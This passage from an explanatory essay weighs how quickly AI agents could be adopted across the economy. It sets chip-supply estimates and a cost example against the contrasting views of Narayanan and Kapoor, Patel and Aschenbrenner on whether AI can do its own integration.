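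The last limit is the number of chips. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, Elliot Stewart summarises an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so these agents could work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs. On cheaper models, the same chips could run almost two billion agents.

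These figures measure hours worked rather than output, and an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does. Any chips that developers use for training or chatbots also wouldn't be available for agents. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, the supply of chips could limit how many people use the best models at once without preventing widespread use of slightly worse ones. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for so many agents.

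### Whether AI can do its own integration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these barriers will keep the spread of AI slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and people using those products. Methods can improve in months, but people and institutions change more slowly, so they expect the economic effects to take decades.

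Narayanan and Kapoor add that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. Their example is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to demand long trials, and a faster or cheaper model doesn't shorten a trial that follows patients for a year.

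The opposite view is that a capable enough AI would do the integrating itself. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is a lack of capability. Companies already hire strangers without redesigning themselves, and an AI that could replace a remote worker would be easier to take on than a person because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes. A firm with one good AI worker could also copy it, whereas it can't be sure how a new human hire will turn out.

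In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that integrating today's limited models takes so much work that many firms may not finish before models arrive that need little integration. Economic use of AI would stay low for years, then jump quite suddenly. Epoch AI describes how such a jump could affect economic growth. Chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, so if AI could fully substitute for workers, the labour supply could grow many times faster than it does today.

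History is weaker evidence about the adoption of AI than it was for computers, because AI can do some of the work of reorganising a firm to use it. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't design a factory. Suppose reorganising a department costs $1 million, of which $700,000 is software and data work and $300,000 is training, negotiation and approvals. If agents do the software and data work reliably at 28% of the human cost, including checking, that part falls to $196,000 and the total to $496,000. The firm reorganises sooner, but it still has to spend the $300,000 until AI can also do the negotiating or the people involved no longer need persuading.

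New firms may avoid part of that cost. An insurer that starts with AI agents has no approval process to replace, just as a manufacturer building its first plant in the 1920s had no line shafts to replace. If incumbents change slowly, new firms can take their customers, so an industry can adopt AI faster than most of the companies in it. New firms are less likely to do this where they need a licence, a long safety record or customers' trust, as in medicine and banking.

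The surveys so far fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect use to grow slowly and the share of firms with profit effects to stay flat. Patel would too, because no current model is the worker he describes. The best agent still falls short of a professional on more than half of the Remote Labor Index projects, and none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

The two views would lead to different predictions if a model met that standard across many kinds of work. Patel would expect firms to take on AI workers at least as fast as they hire people. US employers usually hire around five million people a month, so at that rate they would need less than three years to take on as many AI workers as there are US payroll jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most firms to spend much of that time deciding what AI workers may do without supervision.
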